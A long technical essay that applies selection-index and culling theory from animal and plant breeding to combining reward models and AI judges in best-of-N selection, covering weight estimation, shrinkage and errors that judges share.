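The index's lead over culling also shrinks when one trait dominates, because the breeder can set the other trait's minimum so low that it rejects no candidates, which leaves selection on the dominant score alone. If that score is r times as important as the other, selecting on the index gains √(1 + 1/r²) times as much as selecting on the dominant score alone, which is 12 percent more at r = 2 and 5 percent more at r = 3. Culling with the best minimums does at least as well as the dominant score alone, so the index can't beat it by more than these percentages. Young concluded that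 a breeder with one trait three times as important as another might as well select on that trait and ignore the other.

### Scores that agree and scores that conflict

The correlation between the scores matters more than the selected fraction. For two equally important traits with equal heritability, Young found the following leads:

| Correlation between scores | 50% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
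| 0.5 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 7% |
| −0.5 | 43% | 22% |

If two scores are positively correlated, a candidate that does well on one usually does well on the other, so the methods usually select the same candidates. If the scores are negatively correlated, most candidates with a high sum are strong on one score and weak on the other, and minimums reject many of them. Thresholds are therefore likely to lose more when a developer scores answers for both completeness and brevity than when three reward models all measure overall quality.

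Minimums also can't use a score that should have a negative weight. In one of Young's cases, the first trait is twice as valuable as the second, the records have a correlation of 0.5 and the breeding values have a correlation of −0.4. The best index has weights of 1.2 and −0.48. It subtracts the second record even though the second trait is valuable, because a high second record suggests that the environment inflated both records. The best culling plan uses only the first record, and the index beats it by 9 percent at either selected fraction.

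Finney (1962), in *Genetic gains under three methods of selection*, generalised the formulas to any number of correlated traits. His formula for culling has the same form as Cochran's for two stages, with one term for each minimum. Finney had no formula for the best minimums, so a breeder with more than two traits had to find them by trial and error. He also pointed out that the comparison assumes the breeder wants to maximise a weighted sum. Culling may compare better if the breeder wants to improve one trait while keeping the others unlikely to fall below set limits.

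Campo and Villanueva (1987), in *Experimental comparison of restricted selection index and restricted independent culling levels*, compared the two methods on flour beetles when the breeding aims conflicted. In the first experiment, they kept 10 percent of the beetles and tried to raise adult weight without changing pupal weight, although the two have a strong positive genetic correlation. Pupal weight did not change significantly under either method, but adult weight rose under the index and fell under culling. In the second experiment, they tried to raise egg laying without changing adult weight, and these traits are less strongly correlated. Egg laying rose under both methods, somewhat more under the index, and they judged the methods similar. The difference between methods was larger where the aims conflicted more, as Young's figures would suggest, but each experiment covered only one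 generation, so the evidence for the size of the effect is weak.

### Twenty rounds of selection

Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding*, simulated repeated selection over many cycles. In each cycle, the breeder crossed 50 parents to produce 5,000 plants, estimated two breeding values for each plant, and chose the next 50 parents. The crop was clonally propagated, and 10,000 genes affected the traits, which had a genetic correlation of −0.5. The team simulated 20 years of ordinary breeding to create a realistic starting population, then ran 20 cycles under each method. They repeated the simulation 50 times.

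The index was the sum of the two estimates, weighted by economic importance. Culling was done first on one trait and then on the other. In the "optimal" version, the simulation searched in every cycle for the number of plants to keep at the first step that maximized the chosen parents' average index value. This version therefore used the same economic weights as the index.

With equally important traits, optimal culling and the index produced equivalent gains at accuracies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At an accuracy of 0.99, the index gained 4 percent more after 20 cycles. When Batista and colleagues varied the traits' importance at an accuracy of 0.7, optimal culling was nearly as good as the index.

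Culling did much worse when the breeder kept 10 percent at each step. Batista and colleagues measured each method's gain for a given loss of underlying genetic variation. By that measure, the index was 10 percent more efficient than culling when the traits were equally important, 128 percent more efficient when the second trait was 2.5 times as important as the first, and 310 percent when it was five times as important.

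These figures are large partly because plants are selected on one trait first and then on the other. With an accuracy of 0.7 and a genetic correlation of −0.5, the two estimates have a correlation of about −0.7, so most plants in the top tenth for the first trait are poor on the second. Keeping the best tenth at each step therefore sets very unequal minimums. The minimum for the first trait is 1.28 standard deviations above the average of all 5,000 plants, while the minimum for the second is about 0.25 below it.

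The same calculation shows that equal minimums would keep 28 percent of plants at the first step. The search in the simulation kept an average of 29 percent when the traits were equally important. It kept 93 percent when the second trait was 2.5 times as important and 99 percent when the second trait was five times as important, so there was hardly any selection on the first trait in those cases.

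In the worst case, the 10 percent rule set a stricter minimum on the unimportant trait than on the important one. Under the normal formulas, with economic weights of 1 and 5, its gain in the first cycle is 2.1 standard deviations of one estimate, compared with 11.6 for the index. Selecting on the important trait first would raise the gain to 7.9. The 310 percent therefore comes mostly from putting the strict minimum on the wrong trait.

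Batista and colleagues believe that most plant breeders set thresholds by intuition, guided by how standard varieties perform. They note that these programmes have still delivered genetic gain, but their simulation suggests how much gain a poor threshold can lose. Even the optimal thresholds took more work than the index, because finding them required a search in every cycle, while the index required only a weighted sum.

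### The trade-off that selection creates

The equal gains over 20 cycles are surprising because the index should gain about 18 percent more than equal minimums in the first cycle, if the traits are equally important and the accuracy is 0.7. Batista and colleagues point out that selecting on a sum makes its components increasingly negatively correlated, which slows later gains from the index.

Suppose two traits are uncorrelated, the breeder knows both exactly, and only the plants in the top 10 percent on their sum become parents. A plant that is mediocre on one trait qualifies only if it is outstanding on the other. Among the chosen plants, a high value on one trait therefore tends to go with a lower value on the other.

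Dekkers's *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance* gives the formula introduced earlier for the covariance after selection. Keeping the top 10 percent of plants on the sum of the two traits removes 83 percent of the variance of that sum. If each trait starts with a variance of 1, both variances fall to 0.585 and their covariance falls from 0 to −0.415. The correlation between the traits among the chosen plants is therefore −0.415/0.585, or −0.71. Independent culling would leave these two traits uncorrelated, because a plant's value on one doesn't affect whether it passes the minimum on the other.

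Breeders call the loss of variance through such associations the Bulmer effect. Offspring inherit only part of this loss because genes recombine. In this example, half of the change in the variances and covariance passes to the offspring, so their correlation is −0.26.

Itoh proves in *Changes in genetic correlations by index selection* that the correlation always moves in the unfavourable direction when the index gives equal weight to two equally heritable traits. For example, if the traits start uncorrelated, their heritability is 0.5, and the breeder keeps 10 percent of males and 50 percent of females, his formula gives a correlation of −0.10 after one generation. If selection then stops, half of the change in the variances and covariance disappears in the next generation.

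In the simulation by Batista and colleagues, with an accuracy of 0.99, the genetic correlation became 64 percent more unfavourable over 20 cycles under the index and 29 percent more unfavourable under optimal culling. With an accuracy of 0.3, the figures were 17 and 9 percent. For example, a correlation of −0.5 would reach −0.82 if it became 64 percent more unfavourable.

Batista and colleagues separated genetic variation due to gene frequencies from that due to associations between genes. At an accuracy of 0.99, the standard deviation due to gene frequencies fell by 42 to 46 percent under both the index and culling. But the first trait's overall genetic standard deviation fell by 3 percent under the index, compared with 68 percent under culling. The index left plants that differed widely on each trait but had similar sums, while culling left plants that were similar on both traits.

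*Genetic variance and correlation after selection for two traits* (1980), which combined theory with computer simulation, reached a similar ranking. Among methods that raised both traits, culling tended to leave the least negative correlation between them. Extreme selection, which keeps individuals that are outstanding on at least one trait, left the most negative.

In *Two-trait Selection and the Genetic Correlation II*, Sheridan and Barker (1974) used independent culling to select fruit flies on two bristle counts for 22 generations. They expected the genetic correlation to be lower in lines selected for both counts in the same direction than in lines selected in opposite directions. Individual lines changed unpredictably, and by the end the correlation was significantly higher in the lines selected in the same direction. The result shows that the theory can fail over many generations in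 real populations, but it does not directly test the index, because the experiment used culling, where theory predicts a weaker effect.

The first part of the argument doesn't depend on genetics, so it applies directly to best-of-N. Suppose a developer adds two uncorrelated scores, one for helpfulness and one for correctness, and keeps the best of sixteen answers to each of many prompts. Among the winners, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.54. A developer who looked only at the winners might conclude that the model has to sacrifice correctness to be more helpful, but the scores of all the answers would show no such trade-off.

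Many of those winners are strong on one quality and only fair on the other. A model trained on them might learn to produce the two kinds separately, which would make it harder to find an answer strong on both in the next round. In animals, recombination keeps breaking up such associations, but nothing guarantees that retraining a model will do the same. The breeding results therefore suggest a possible problem but don't predict its size. The developer can check for it by comparing the correlation between the scores across all answers before and after each round of training.

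### Why fresh variation matters

Despite these losses, repeated selection can achieve far more than a single round, as long as each round produces new variation. *Multi-Stage Bean Machine Visualization* illustrates this with an interactive simulation in which the best draw in one round becomes the average of the next. The total gain rises in proportion to the number of rounds, but only roughly with the logarithm of the number of draws in each round.

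For example, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Ten rounds of 100 draws use the same total but gain 10 × 2.51, or 25.1 standard deviations. Five hundred rounds of two draws gain 282. Selecting repeatedly from one fixed pool has no such advantage, because no sequence of cuts can find a better answer than the pool's best.

These figures assume perfect scores and draws that vary as widely around each new winner as they did at the start. Breeding populations are far from meeting these assumptions. In the simulation by Batista and colleagues, the standard deviation due to gene frequencies fell by about a third in 20 cycles at an accuracy of 0.7, and by more at higher accuracy.

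Finney warned against applying the formula for one round of selection to many generations. Selection lowers the variance and skews the distribution, so later gains are usually smaller than a normal distribution implies. The formula may stay fairly accurate over several generations of mild selection, but keeping less than a tenth of the candidates each time could quickly make it unreliable. He noted that the formula therefore holds best where selection achieves least. A developer who trains on selected outputs should measure how much the answers still vary after each round before projecting further gains.

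### Comparisons between reward models

AI researchers have compared similar rules for combining reward models, often under other names. In early work, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three:

- **Mean optimization** averages the scores, which is an index with equal weights.
- **Worst-case optimization** uses the lowest score, which is independent culling with one rising minimum for all the models.
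- **Uncertainty-weighted optimization** takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models' scores.

The last two are designed to be cautious. Coste and colleagues argue that a single model that overrates an answer can inflate the mean, while the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. They report that in their tests, which included a version with 25 percent of the training labels wrong, the cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimization and improved best-of-N performance by up to 70 percent. That improvement comes from both the caution and the use of several models, so it doesn't measure how much better the lowest score is than the mean.

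*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found less support for using the minimum. It tested the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The minimum did worse overall, although it and the mean minus the standard deviation slightly outperformed the plain mean for smaller models on a summarisation task.

Subtracting a measure of disagreement from the mean score differs from both an ordinary index and independent culling. In the earlier example, answer A scored 6.0, −0.5 and −0.5, and answer B scored 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean minus the standard deviation is −1.4 for A and 1.0 for B, so the rule avoids the probable mistake of choosing A. But it also penalizes a good answer that one model badly underrates. Cochran's theorem can justify the penalty if expected merit is lower for answers on which the models disagree. A developer can check this on answers of known quality.

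More recently, Afrin and Shihab tested six rules alongside their theory of shared errors. They drew 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems and had five reward models and judges score every answer. They used 120 problems to fit the rules and kept another 120 for the final test, where an answer counted as good only if it was right. At least one of the 32 answers was right on 44 of those 120 problems. The rules chose a right answer this often:

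| Rule | Right choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which models hidden influences that the judges share | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Non-negative weights based on the error covariance | 13 |

None of the differences from the plain mean was statistically reliable. Using all five judges raised the share of right choices by 2.8 percentage points over the single-judge average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. But the advantage over the best single judge, chosen on the fitting problems, was not reliable, so a developer who already knows which judge is best has less evidence for adding the other four.

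The result doesn't establish that the rules are equally good. The interval for the covariance weights runs from two fewer right choices than the plain mean to five more. On a base of twelve, that is 17 percent worse to 42 percent better, a range that includes most of the leads in Young's tables.

The rules were also unlikely to differ much in this test. The answers came from one small model that solved only 3 percent of the problems per attempt, and all five judges graded the same quality. If their scores were positively correlated, Young's figures for two traits would suggest that an index would lead by only a few percent, or less than one extra right answer in this test. Judging from the width of the interval, detecting a 5 percent improvement over the plain mean would take about 4,000 problems of this kind.

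## Can the weights be estimated well enough?

Young's tables assume that the breeder knows the right index weights. In practice the weights come from data, and errors in them can easily cancel a lead of 5 or 10 percent. That may be one reason no weighting rule reliably beat the plain mean in the test with five judges.

### What the data have to supply

The Smith-Hazel equations take three inputs: the scores' covariances with one another (P), their covariances with each trait's true merit (G), and the importance of each trait (a). P is the easiest to estimate because it requires only scores, and a developer can score thousands of answers.

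Errors in the economic weights, which represent how important each trait is, do less harm than one might expect. *The effect of errors in the economic weights on the accuracy of selection indexes*, by Vandepitte and Hazel, tests this on a pig index. Setting any one trait's weight 50 percent too high or too low reduced the index's efficiency by less than 1 percent.

The loss is small because an index with the wrong weights achieves the best index's gain multiplied by the correlation between the two indices. Suppose five uncorrelated scores should have equal weights, but the breeder makes one weight 50 percent too large. That index has a correlation of 0.984 with the best one, so it loses 1.6 percent of the gain. If the breeder doubles the weight instead, the loss is 5 percent.

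G is the hardest input to estimate because it involves true merit. If experts can establish the merit of a sample of answers, a developer can regress merit on the scores to estimate the weights directly. Breeders never observe a breeding value, so they instead infer G from the resemblance between relatives.

Kumar, Burdon and Garrick, in *Impact of Errors of Estimating Multivariate Genetic Parameters on Selection Efficiency*, simulate the usual design, with families of 15 half-siblings. Half-siblings share a quarter of the genetic variance, so the breeder estimates the variance between families and multiplies it by four, which also multiplies the error by four. For a trait with a total variance of 1 and a heritability of 0.25, the estimated genetic variance has a standard error of about 0.15 with 25 families (375 animals), and still about 0.05 with 200 families.

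A developer without expert grades can try something similar by having a judge grade each answer twice. The covariance between the two grades excludes errors that change from call to call but still includes any mistake the judge makes both times. Breeders have the same problem with siblings raised in the same environment.

### How much gain the errors cost

Cochran calculated the loss for the simpler case, where the selector observes merit in a sample and fits the weights by regression. With five scores and a true accuracy of 0.5, an index fitted on 10 cases keeps about 45 percent of the possible gain, and one fitted on 30 cases keeps about 80 percent. With a true accuracy of 0.7, it takes about 45 cases to keep 95 percent.

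A simple approximation comes within about one percentage point of these figures. For p scores, n cases and a true accuracy of R,

**share of gain kept ≈ R / √(R² + (p − 1)(1 − R²)/(n − p − 2))**

The second term under the root is the variance that errors in the weights add to the index. It contains p − 1 instead of p because an error that scales all the weights equally leaves the ranking unchanged. With five scores, 30 cases and R = 0.5, the term is 4 × 0.75/23 = 0.13, and the share is 0.5/√0.38 = 0.81.

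Testing the weights on the data used to fit them doesn't reveal this loss. In the same example, the fitted index has an accuracy of about 0.62 on the 30 cases used to fit it and about 0.41 on new ones. A developer therefore has to test the weights on new answers.

Cochran also pointed out that leaving out weak scores can raise the gain. A weak score adds little to the true accuracy, but its weight is as hard to estimate as any other. Suppose the best two of the five scores have an accuracy of 0.45 together, compared with 0.5 for all five. The approximation gives these accuracies for the fitted indices:

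| Cases used for fitting | Two best scores | All five scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The two indices perform equally well at about 40 cases. The comparison assumes the developer already knew which two scores were best. Picking them from the same 30 cases adds another source of error.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against dropping weak judges. Li compared the full panel with the most accurate few on four benchmarks where judges choose the better of two answers. Without a final calibration step, dropping weak judges could improve raw accuracy. But after calibration on labelled pairs, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top five on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, with 174 reward models, the full panel's average log loss was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the top five.

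This doesn't contradict Cochran. Li estimated only one number per judge, its accuracy, and had about 930 labelled pairs on RewardBench 2 to do it. The method is also cautious with scarce data, giving a judge that was right on three pairs out of three the same weight as a judge that is right 80 percent of the time. And Li wanted a trustworthy probability, which matters when a developer is deciding whether an answer is worth verifying, whereas best-of-N only requires the right ranking.

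### The breeders' remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop estimating the weights. In 1962, Williams proposed the *base index*, which multiplies each record by its trait's economic value and adds up the results. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* explains that he meant it for small samples, where the estimated covariance matrices may be impossible and the fitted weights may be biased. The base index ignores heritabilities and correlations, and Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa note that nobody has shown that it maximizes the correlation with merit.

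Kumar and colleagues compared the base index with the fitted index for two to four traits, using 1,000 simulated samples for each setting. The base index achieved 82.9 percent of the possible gain on average, whatever the sample size. The fitted index achieved 70.9 percent with 25 families and 95.3 percent with 200.

A compromise did better than either. It takes a weighted average of the fitted weights b and the economic values a:

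**b\* = k b + (1 − k) a**

When k is 1, this is the fitted index, and when k is 0, it is the base index. The best k rose with the amount of data:

| Families of 15 | Best k | Improvement in gain over the fitted index |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.65 | 40.4% |
| 50 | 0.75 | 17.7% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 0.91 | 2.3% |

The simulation could find the best k because the true parameters were known. If a breeder calculates expected gain from the estimates, k = 1 will always look best, because the calculation assumes the fitted weights are correct. Choosing k from the sample size alone lost some of the improvement.

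A developer can shrink judge weights towards equality in the same way. If the fitted weights for three judges are 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, a k of 0.65 changes them to 0.70, 0.31 and −0.01. The negative weight almost disappears, which is appropriate if there are too few data to support it. The developer can use held-out labelled answers to help choose k.

Hayes and Hill's *bending*, published in 1981, shrinks the covariance estimates instead of the weights. Estimates from small samples tend to exaggerate the differences in heritability between combinations of traits. The highest comes out too high and the lowest too low, sometimes below zero, which is impossible. If B is the covariance matrix calculated between families and W the one within them, bending replaces B with

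**B\* = (1 − γ) B + γ v W**

where v is the average eigenvalue of W⁻¹B and γ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two traits and the eigenvalues are 2.9 and 0.7. With 15 animals per family, they imply heritabilities of 0.45 and −0.08 for two combinations of the traits. A γ of 0.27 moves both eigenvalues towards their average of 1.8, and the heritabilities become 0.39 and 0. At γ = 1 all combinations have the same heritability, and the result is the base index again.

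In one setting that Kumar and colleagues simulated, with 50 families and three traits, shrinking the weights kept 85.6 percent of the possible gain at the best k. Bending kept 83.5 percent at the best γ, and 78.2 percent at the γ that Hayes and Hill recommended for that sample size. The difference between the two methods is small compared with the benefit of shrinking at all when data are scarce. But the simulation assumed the economic values were exactly right, which favours the method that shrinks towards them.

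Impossible matrices also arise when breeders combine estimates from different studies. *Adding gastrointestinal parasite resistance to the breeding objective in hair sheep* describes a genetic covariance matrix for five traits that failed this check. Without correction, such a matrix can give an index a calculated accuracy above 1. A developer who takes some correlations between judges from one benchmark and some from another runs the same risk.

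With enough data, these precautions matter less. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* found no significant differences between index results using a known genetic matrix and those using an estimated one.

### Weights for choosing within a prompt

Labels on AI answers are scarce because experts have to write them, and a developer can easily use them to make the wrong comparison. Best-of-N needs weights that predict which answer to a given prompt is better. A regression on answers pooled from many prompts also gives weight to scores that predict which prompts draw poor answers.

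In Landesberg's benchmark, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but 0.27 within a prompt. Only 26 percent of the variance in the grades and 19 percent of the variance in the reference scores lay within prompts, so the within-prompt part contributed only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06, to the overall 0.47. The rest, about seven eighths of the correlation, came from differences between prompts, which are of no use in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

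Suppose one reward model predicts well which prompts are hard, and another predicts well which answers to the same prompt are better. The pooled regression may give most of the weight to the first, which is nearly useless for reranking. The developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and the labels before fitting. This requires several labelled answers per prompt, because a hundred labels on a hundred different prompts provide no differences within prompts. A hundred labels spread over 25 prompts provide 75 independent differences.

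Lower accuracy also makes the weights harder to estimate. Cochran's problem is much worse with five scores whose best index has an accuracy of 0.27. Weights estimated from 30 independent cases then give about 56 percent of the gain, and reaching 80 percent takes about 100 cases.

Recalibrating a single judge can't solve the problem. When Landesberg adjusted the grades of several judges with a curve that never reverses their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23 percent on average, but the share of the possible improvement that the judges captured did not rise. Adding answer length to the adjustment raised that share by 2.6 percentage points, largely by breaking ties, but it also made the judges agree less often with the reference about which of two answers was better.

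Better measurements may help more than better weights. The judge in the main test used only about 20 different grades, so two thirds of the pairs it graded were tied. Landesberg also showed it 7,000 pairs side by side and asked which answer was better. Ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible improvement that was captured rose from 21 to 61 percent. Five hundred of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both shares. In stricter tests that compared every pair among four answers and counted the tokens used, the side-by-side method did worse than grading each answer separately, so a developer should test it on their own task.

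### When the reference is itself a judge

Developers often replace expert labels with a stronger model's grades, but those grades contain errors too. If a developer calculates each judge's error by subtracting the reference grade from the judge's score, a reference grade that is one point too high makes every judge's calculated error one point too low. Afrin and Shihab show that the reference's noise therefore looks like an error that all the judges share. If this noise is independent of the judges' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to every entry of their estimated error covariance matrix.

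In the earlier example, two reward models have independent errors with variances of 1 and 3. Measured against a reference whose noise has a variance of 1, the errors appear to have variances of 2 and 4 and a covariance of 1. The developer would wrongly conclude that the models' errors are correlated. The best index would also seem to have an error variance of 1.75 instead of 0.75.

The best weights, however, don't change. Solving for them with the inflated matrix again gives 0.75 and 0.25, because adding the same amount to every entry raises the error variance of every index equally, as long as the weights add up to 1. Weighting each model by its apparent error variance alone incorrectly gives 0.67 and 0.33. So independent noise in the reference distorts the estimated accuracy and any shortcut that ignores covariances, but does not bias the full solution. The noise does mean the developer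 needs more data. If the reference has an accuracy of 0.7 and the index a true accuracy of 0.5, the R in Cochran's problem is effectively 0.35.

A reference that shares errors with one of the models does more damage. Suppose the reference's noise has a covariance of 1 with the noisier model's error, perhaps because the two come from the same family. Both models then appear to have an error variance of 2 and uncorrelated errors, so the developer weights them equally and loses all the benefit of the second model.

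Afrin and Shihab remove independent noise in the references by using two of them. The developer subtracts each reference separately from the judges' scores, which gives two sets of errors, and calculates the covariances between the sets. Each reference's noise appears in only one set. If the two noises are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, they drop out of the covariances and leave the judges' true error covariance. Breeders use the same principle when they estimate genetic variance from relatives raised apart, which share genes but not surroundings.

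The method worked in simulation, where the corrected variance stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 at every noise level. Finding two suitable references is harder. The rankings of two real reference models from different families correlated at 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two references that both track quality and make independent errors should correlate positively, so the assumptions fail for the open-ended prompts. Pairing a formal check with a judge is more credible, but only some tasks allow a formal check.

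Guaranteeing an estimate takes a lot of data, even with good references. In the mathematics test, Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers for estimating the error variance of a combined score. The typical estimate was 0.017, and the safety margin needed to guarantee it was about 0.61. They calculate that reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The guarantee covers the worst case, so estimating useful weights may take far fewer pairs.

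### Plain mean, fitted index or cutoff

Psychologists have argued about equal weights for decades. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) recounts that Wainer considered them beneficial in almost any circumstance, while Pruzek and Frederick thought they helped only in very limited situations. The review describes a tradeoff between bias and variance, since equal weights are usually wrong but don't change from sample to sample. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) similarly argues that equal weights can outperform estimated weights when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences between them.

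Cochran's problem makes this condition more precise. The plain mean keeps a fixed share of the best index's gain, while the fitted index keeps a share that grows with the number of labels. For five scores, the fitted index overtakes the plain mean at roughly these numbers of independent, exactly labelled cases:

| Share of gain that the plain mean keeps | Best accuracy 0.27 | Best accuracy 0.5 | Best accuracy 0.7 |
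|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97 | 28 | 14 |
| 90% | 224 | 58 | 25 |
| 95% | 478 | 118 | 46 |

If the judges are about equally good, the plain mean is close to the best index, and weights fitted to a few dozen labels won't improve on it. If the judges differ widely in quality, fitted weights beat the mean with far fewer labels. Shrinking the fitted weights towards equality reduces the number of labels needed in both cases.

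The published results fit this pattern. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) used 33 reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which probably varied a good deal in quality. Weighted combinations chose right answers up to 11.2 percentage points more often than the plain average. Weights fitted to known answers beat the plain average by 7.8 percent across tasks, and keeping only the best verifiers beat it by 3.6 percent. But a larger panel needs more labels. At an accuracy of 0.5, with a plain mean that keeps 80 percent of the gain, the break-even point rises from 28 cases for a panel of five to about 206 for a panel of 33.

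In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025), language models graded one another's answers. The unweighted average of their scores chose better answers than the individual judges did, and weighting each judge by its estimated reliability improved the choices further.

The best minimum for each score depends on the same weights as an index, so a developer with few labels can't avoid estimation errors by setting minimums instead. If a developer keeps 10 percent of answers and wrongly believes that one of two independent, equally important scores matters twice as much as the other, the mistake reduces the gain from minimums by 8 percent and the gain from an index by 5 percent. The mistaken index still gains more than the best minimums, and would do so until its weights were wrong by a factor of about 2.7. When merit is additive and labels are scarce, the plain mean is therefore a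 better fallback than a set of minimums.

A simple cutoff is the better choice when the meaning of the score is known without fitting, as when a program that fails a valid test must be wrong. But where to set a floor on a statistical score depends on the score's accuracy. In the earlier safety example, a developer who believes that the safety score has a correlation of 0.99 with actual safety would accept a very useful answer that scores 0.68 below average, expecting a 99 percent chance that it is safe. If the correlation is really 0.6, the chance is only 77 percent. Labels are also least informative here, because dangerous answers are rare. If 2 percent of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of containing none.

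## Do the scores share their errors?

Averaging scores reduces error only where the errors in one score offset those in another. If five reward models all overrate long answers, their average will too, however the developer weights them. The value of an extra score therefore depends on both its accuracy and how independent its errors are of those in the scores the developer already has.

### The effective number of scores

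Suppose J judges score an answer, each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the summed errors has J variance terms of σ² each and J(J − 1) covariance terms that average ρσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by J and its variance by J²:

**error variance of the mean = σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J**

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The panel is therefore worth a smaller number of independent scores:

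**effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)**

The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s. When ρ is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many judges the developer adds.

| Judges | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.4 | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 33 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
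| Unlimited | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

If two equally good judges have errors with the same variance as true merit, each has an accuracy of 0.707. Averaging their scores raises accuracy to 0.816 if their errors are independent, 0.756 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and only 0.716 if the correlation is 0.9. In best-of-16, the second judge adds 0.19, 0.09 and 0.02 standard deviations of merit in these three cases. Even an unlimited panel with an error correlation of 0.5 would only match two independent judges.

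### One animal, one environment

Breeders face the same limit when they measure one animal several times. The breeding textbook on Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge site, explains that some environmental effects change from one record to the next, while others stay with the animal. Averaging the records reduces only the effects that change.

*Heritability and genetic correlation estimates of semen production traits with litter traits* reports that semen volume in Duroc boars has a genetic variance of 1,025, a variance of 720 from the permanent environment, and a variance of 1,808 from effects that change between records. One record therefore has an accuracy of 0.54, and the average of ten has an accuracy of 0.73. Adding more records cannot raise the accuracy above 0.77. The errors of two records have a correlation of 720/2,528, or 0.28, so a boar's records are never more informative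 than 3.5 independent ones.

Measuring relatives avoids this limit because they share the boar's genes but, if raised apart from him, not his environment. By the formula for offspring averages, measuring nineteen sons from different mothers once each gives the breeder slightly more information about the boar's genes than any number of records on the boar himself.

In crop trials, the shared error comes from the site. A variety may suit one location unusually well, and every plot there then overrates it. *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials* gives the highest heritability that unlimited plots at l locations can reach:

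**maximum heritability = V_G / (V_G + V_GL / l)**

V_G is the genetic variance, and V_GL is the variance that arises because varieties respond differently to different locations. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* applies this to oat trials in Quebec from 2013 to 2019. The trials needed an average of 8.4 locations to reach a heritability of 0.75 across the whole region, which implies that V_GL was roughly 2.8 times V_G. At a single location, heritability would have reached only about 0.26, even with unlimited plots.

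Calling one AI judge repeatedly is like adding plots at the same location. It averages out random error but not the errors that every call shares. Using a different judge is like adding a new location, but if both judges learned from the same data, they may still share some errors, as neighboring fields would.

### A second stage with the same errors

Shared errors are especially harmful in staged selection, because candidates survive the first stage partly through errors in their favour. Suppose a developer has the same two judges, keeps the best sixth of a large pool on the first judge's score, and then keeps the best quarter of those on the sum of both scores. The first-stage survivors' first scores average 2.12 standard deviations of merit above the mean, but only half of that, 1.06, reflects higher merit, and the rest is error.

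If the second judge's errors are independent, it rates the survivors at 1.06 on average, which is correct. If its errors are correlated with the first judge's, it repeats part of the overrating. The two-stage formula gives the total gain:

| Error correlation | Second judge's average rating of the survivors | Its accuracy among the survivors | Gain from both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 1.74 |
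| 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.49 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 0.42 | 1.53 |

Selecting the same one in 24 on the first judge alone gains 1.51, so the second judge is almost useless at an error correlation of 0.9. Its accuracy among the survivors barely exceeds the first judge's own 0.41. It still rates the survivors at 2.01, which seems to confirm the first judge's choices. But a higher error correlation raises this rating while reducing what the second judge contributes, so a developer who takes the agreement as evidence that the first stage works can be misled.

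A less accurate second judge can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the first judge has an accuracy of 0.707. If the developer adds a judge with an accuracy of 0.8 whose errors have a correlation of 0.75 with the first judge's, the best index of the two gives the first judge no weight and has an accuracy of 0.8. If the developer instead adds a judge with an accuracy of 0.707 whose errors are independent of the first judge's, the best index has an accuracy of 0.816.

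### Why agreement cannot rule out shared error

Developers often treat disagreement between judges as a warning sign. Afrin and Shihab show which errors it can detect. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. For J judges, with disagreement measured as the average squared distance from the panel's mean,

**error variance of the mean = Var(c) + Var(u) / J**

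**expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J**

The shared part of the error moves all the scores together, so it doesn't contribute to their disagreement. The disagreement comes from the individual part, which is also the part that averaging reduces.

Two panels each have five judges, and every judge has an error variance of 1. In the first panel, 0.8 of that variance is shared, so the expected disagreement is only 0.16, but the panel's mean score has an error variance of 0.84. In the second, 0.1 is shared, so the expected disagreement is 0.72 and the mean has an error variance of 0.28. The first panel's mean has three times the error variance of the second's, even though its judges disagree less.

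Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can measure the shared error. Suppose a quantity h, such as a bonus for length, varies between answers to a prompt and averages zero. Each score is merit plus error, so adding h to every answer's true merit and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If h is a bonus for length, the scores fit equally well whether longer answers are better or every judge overrates length.

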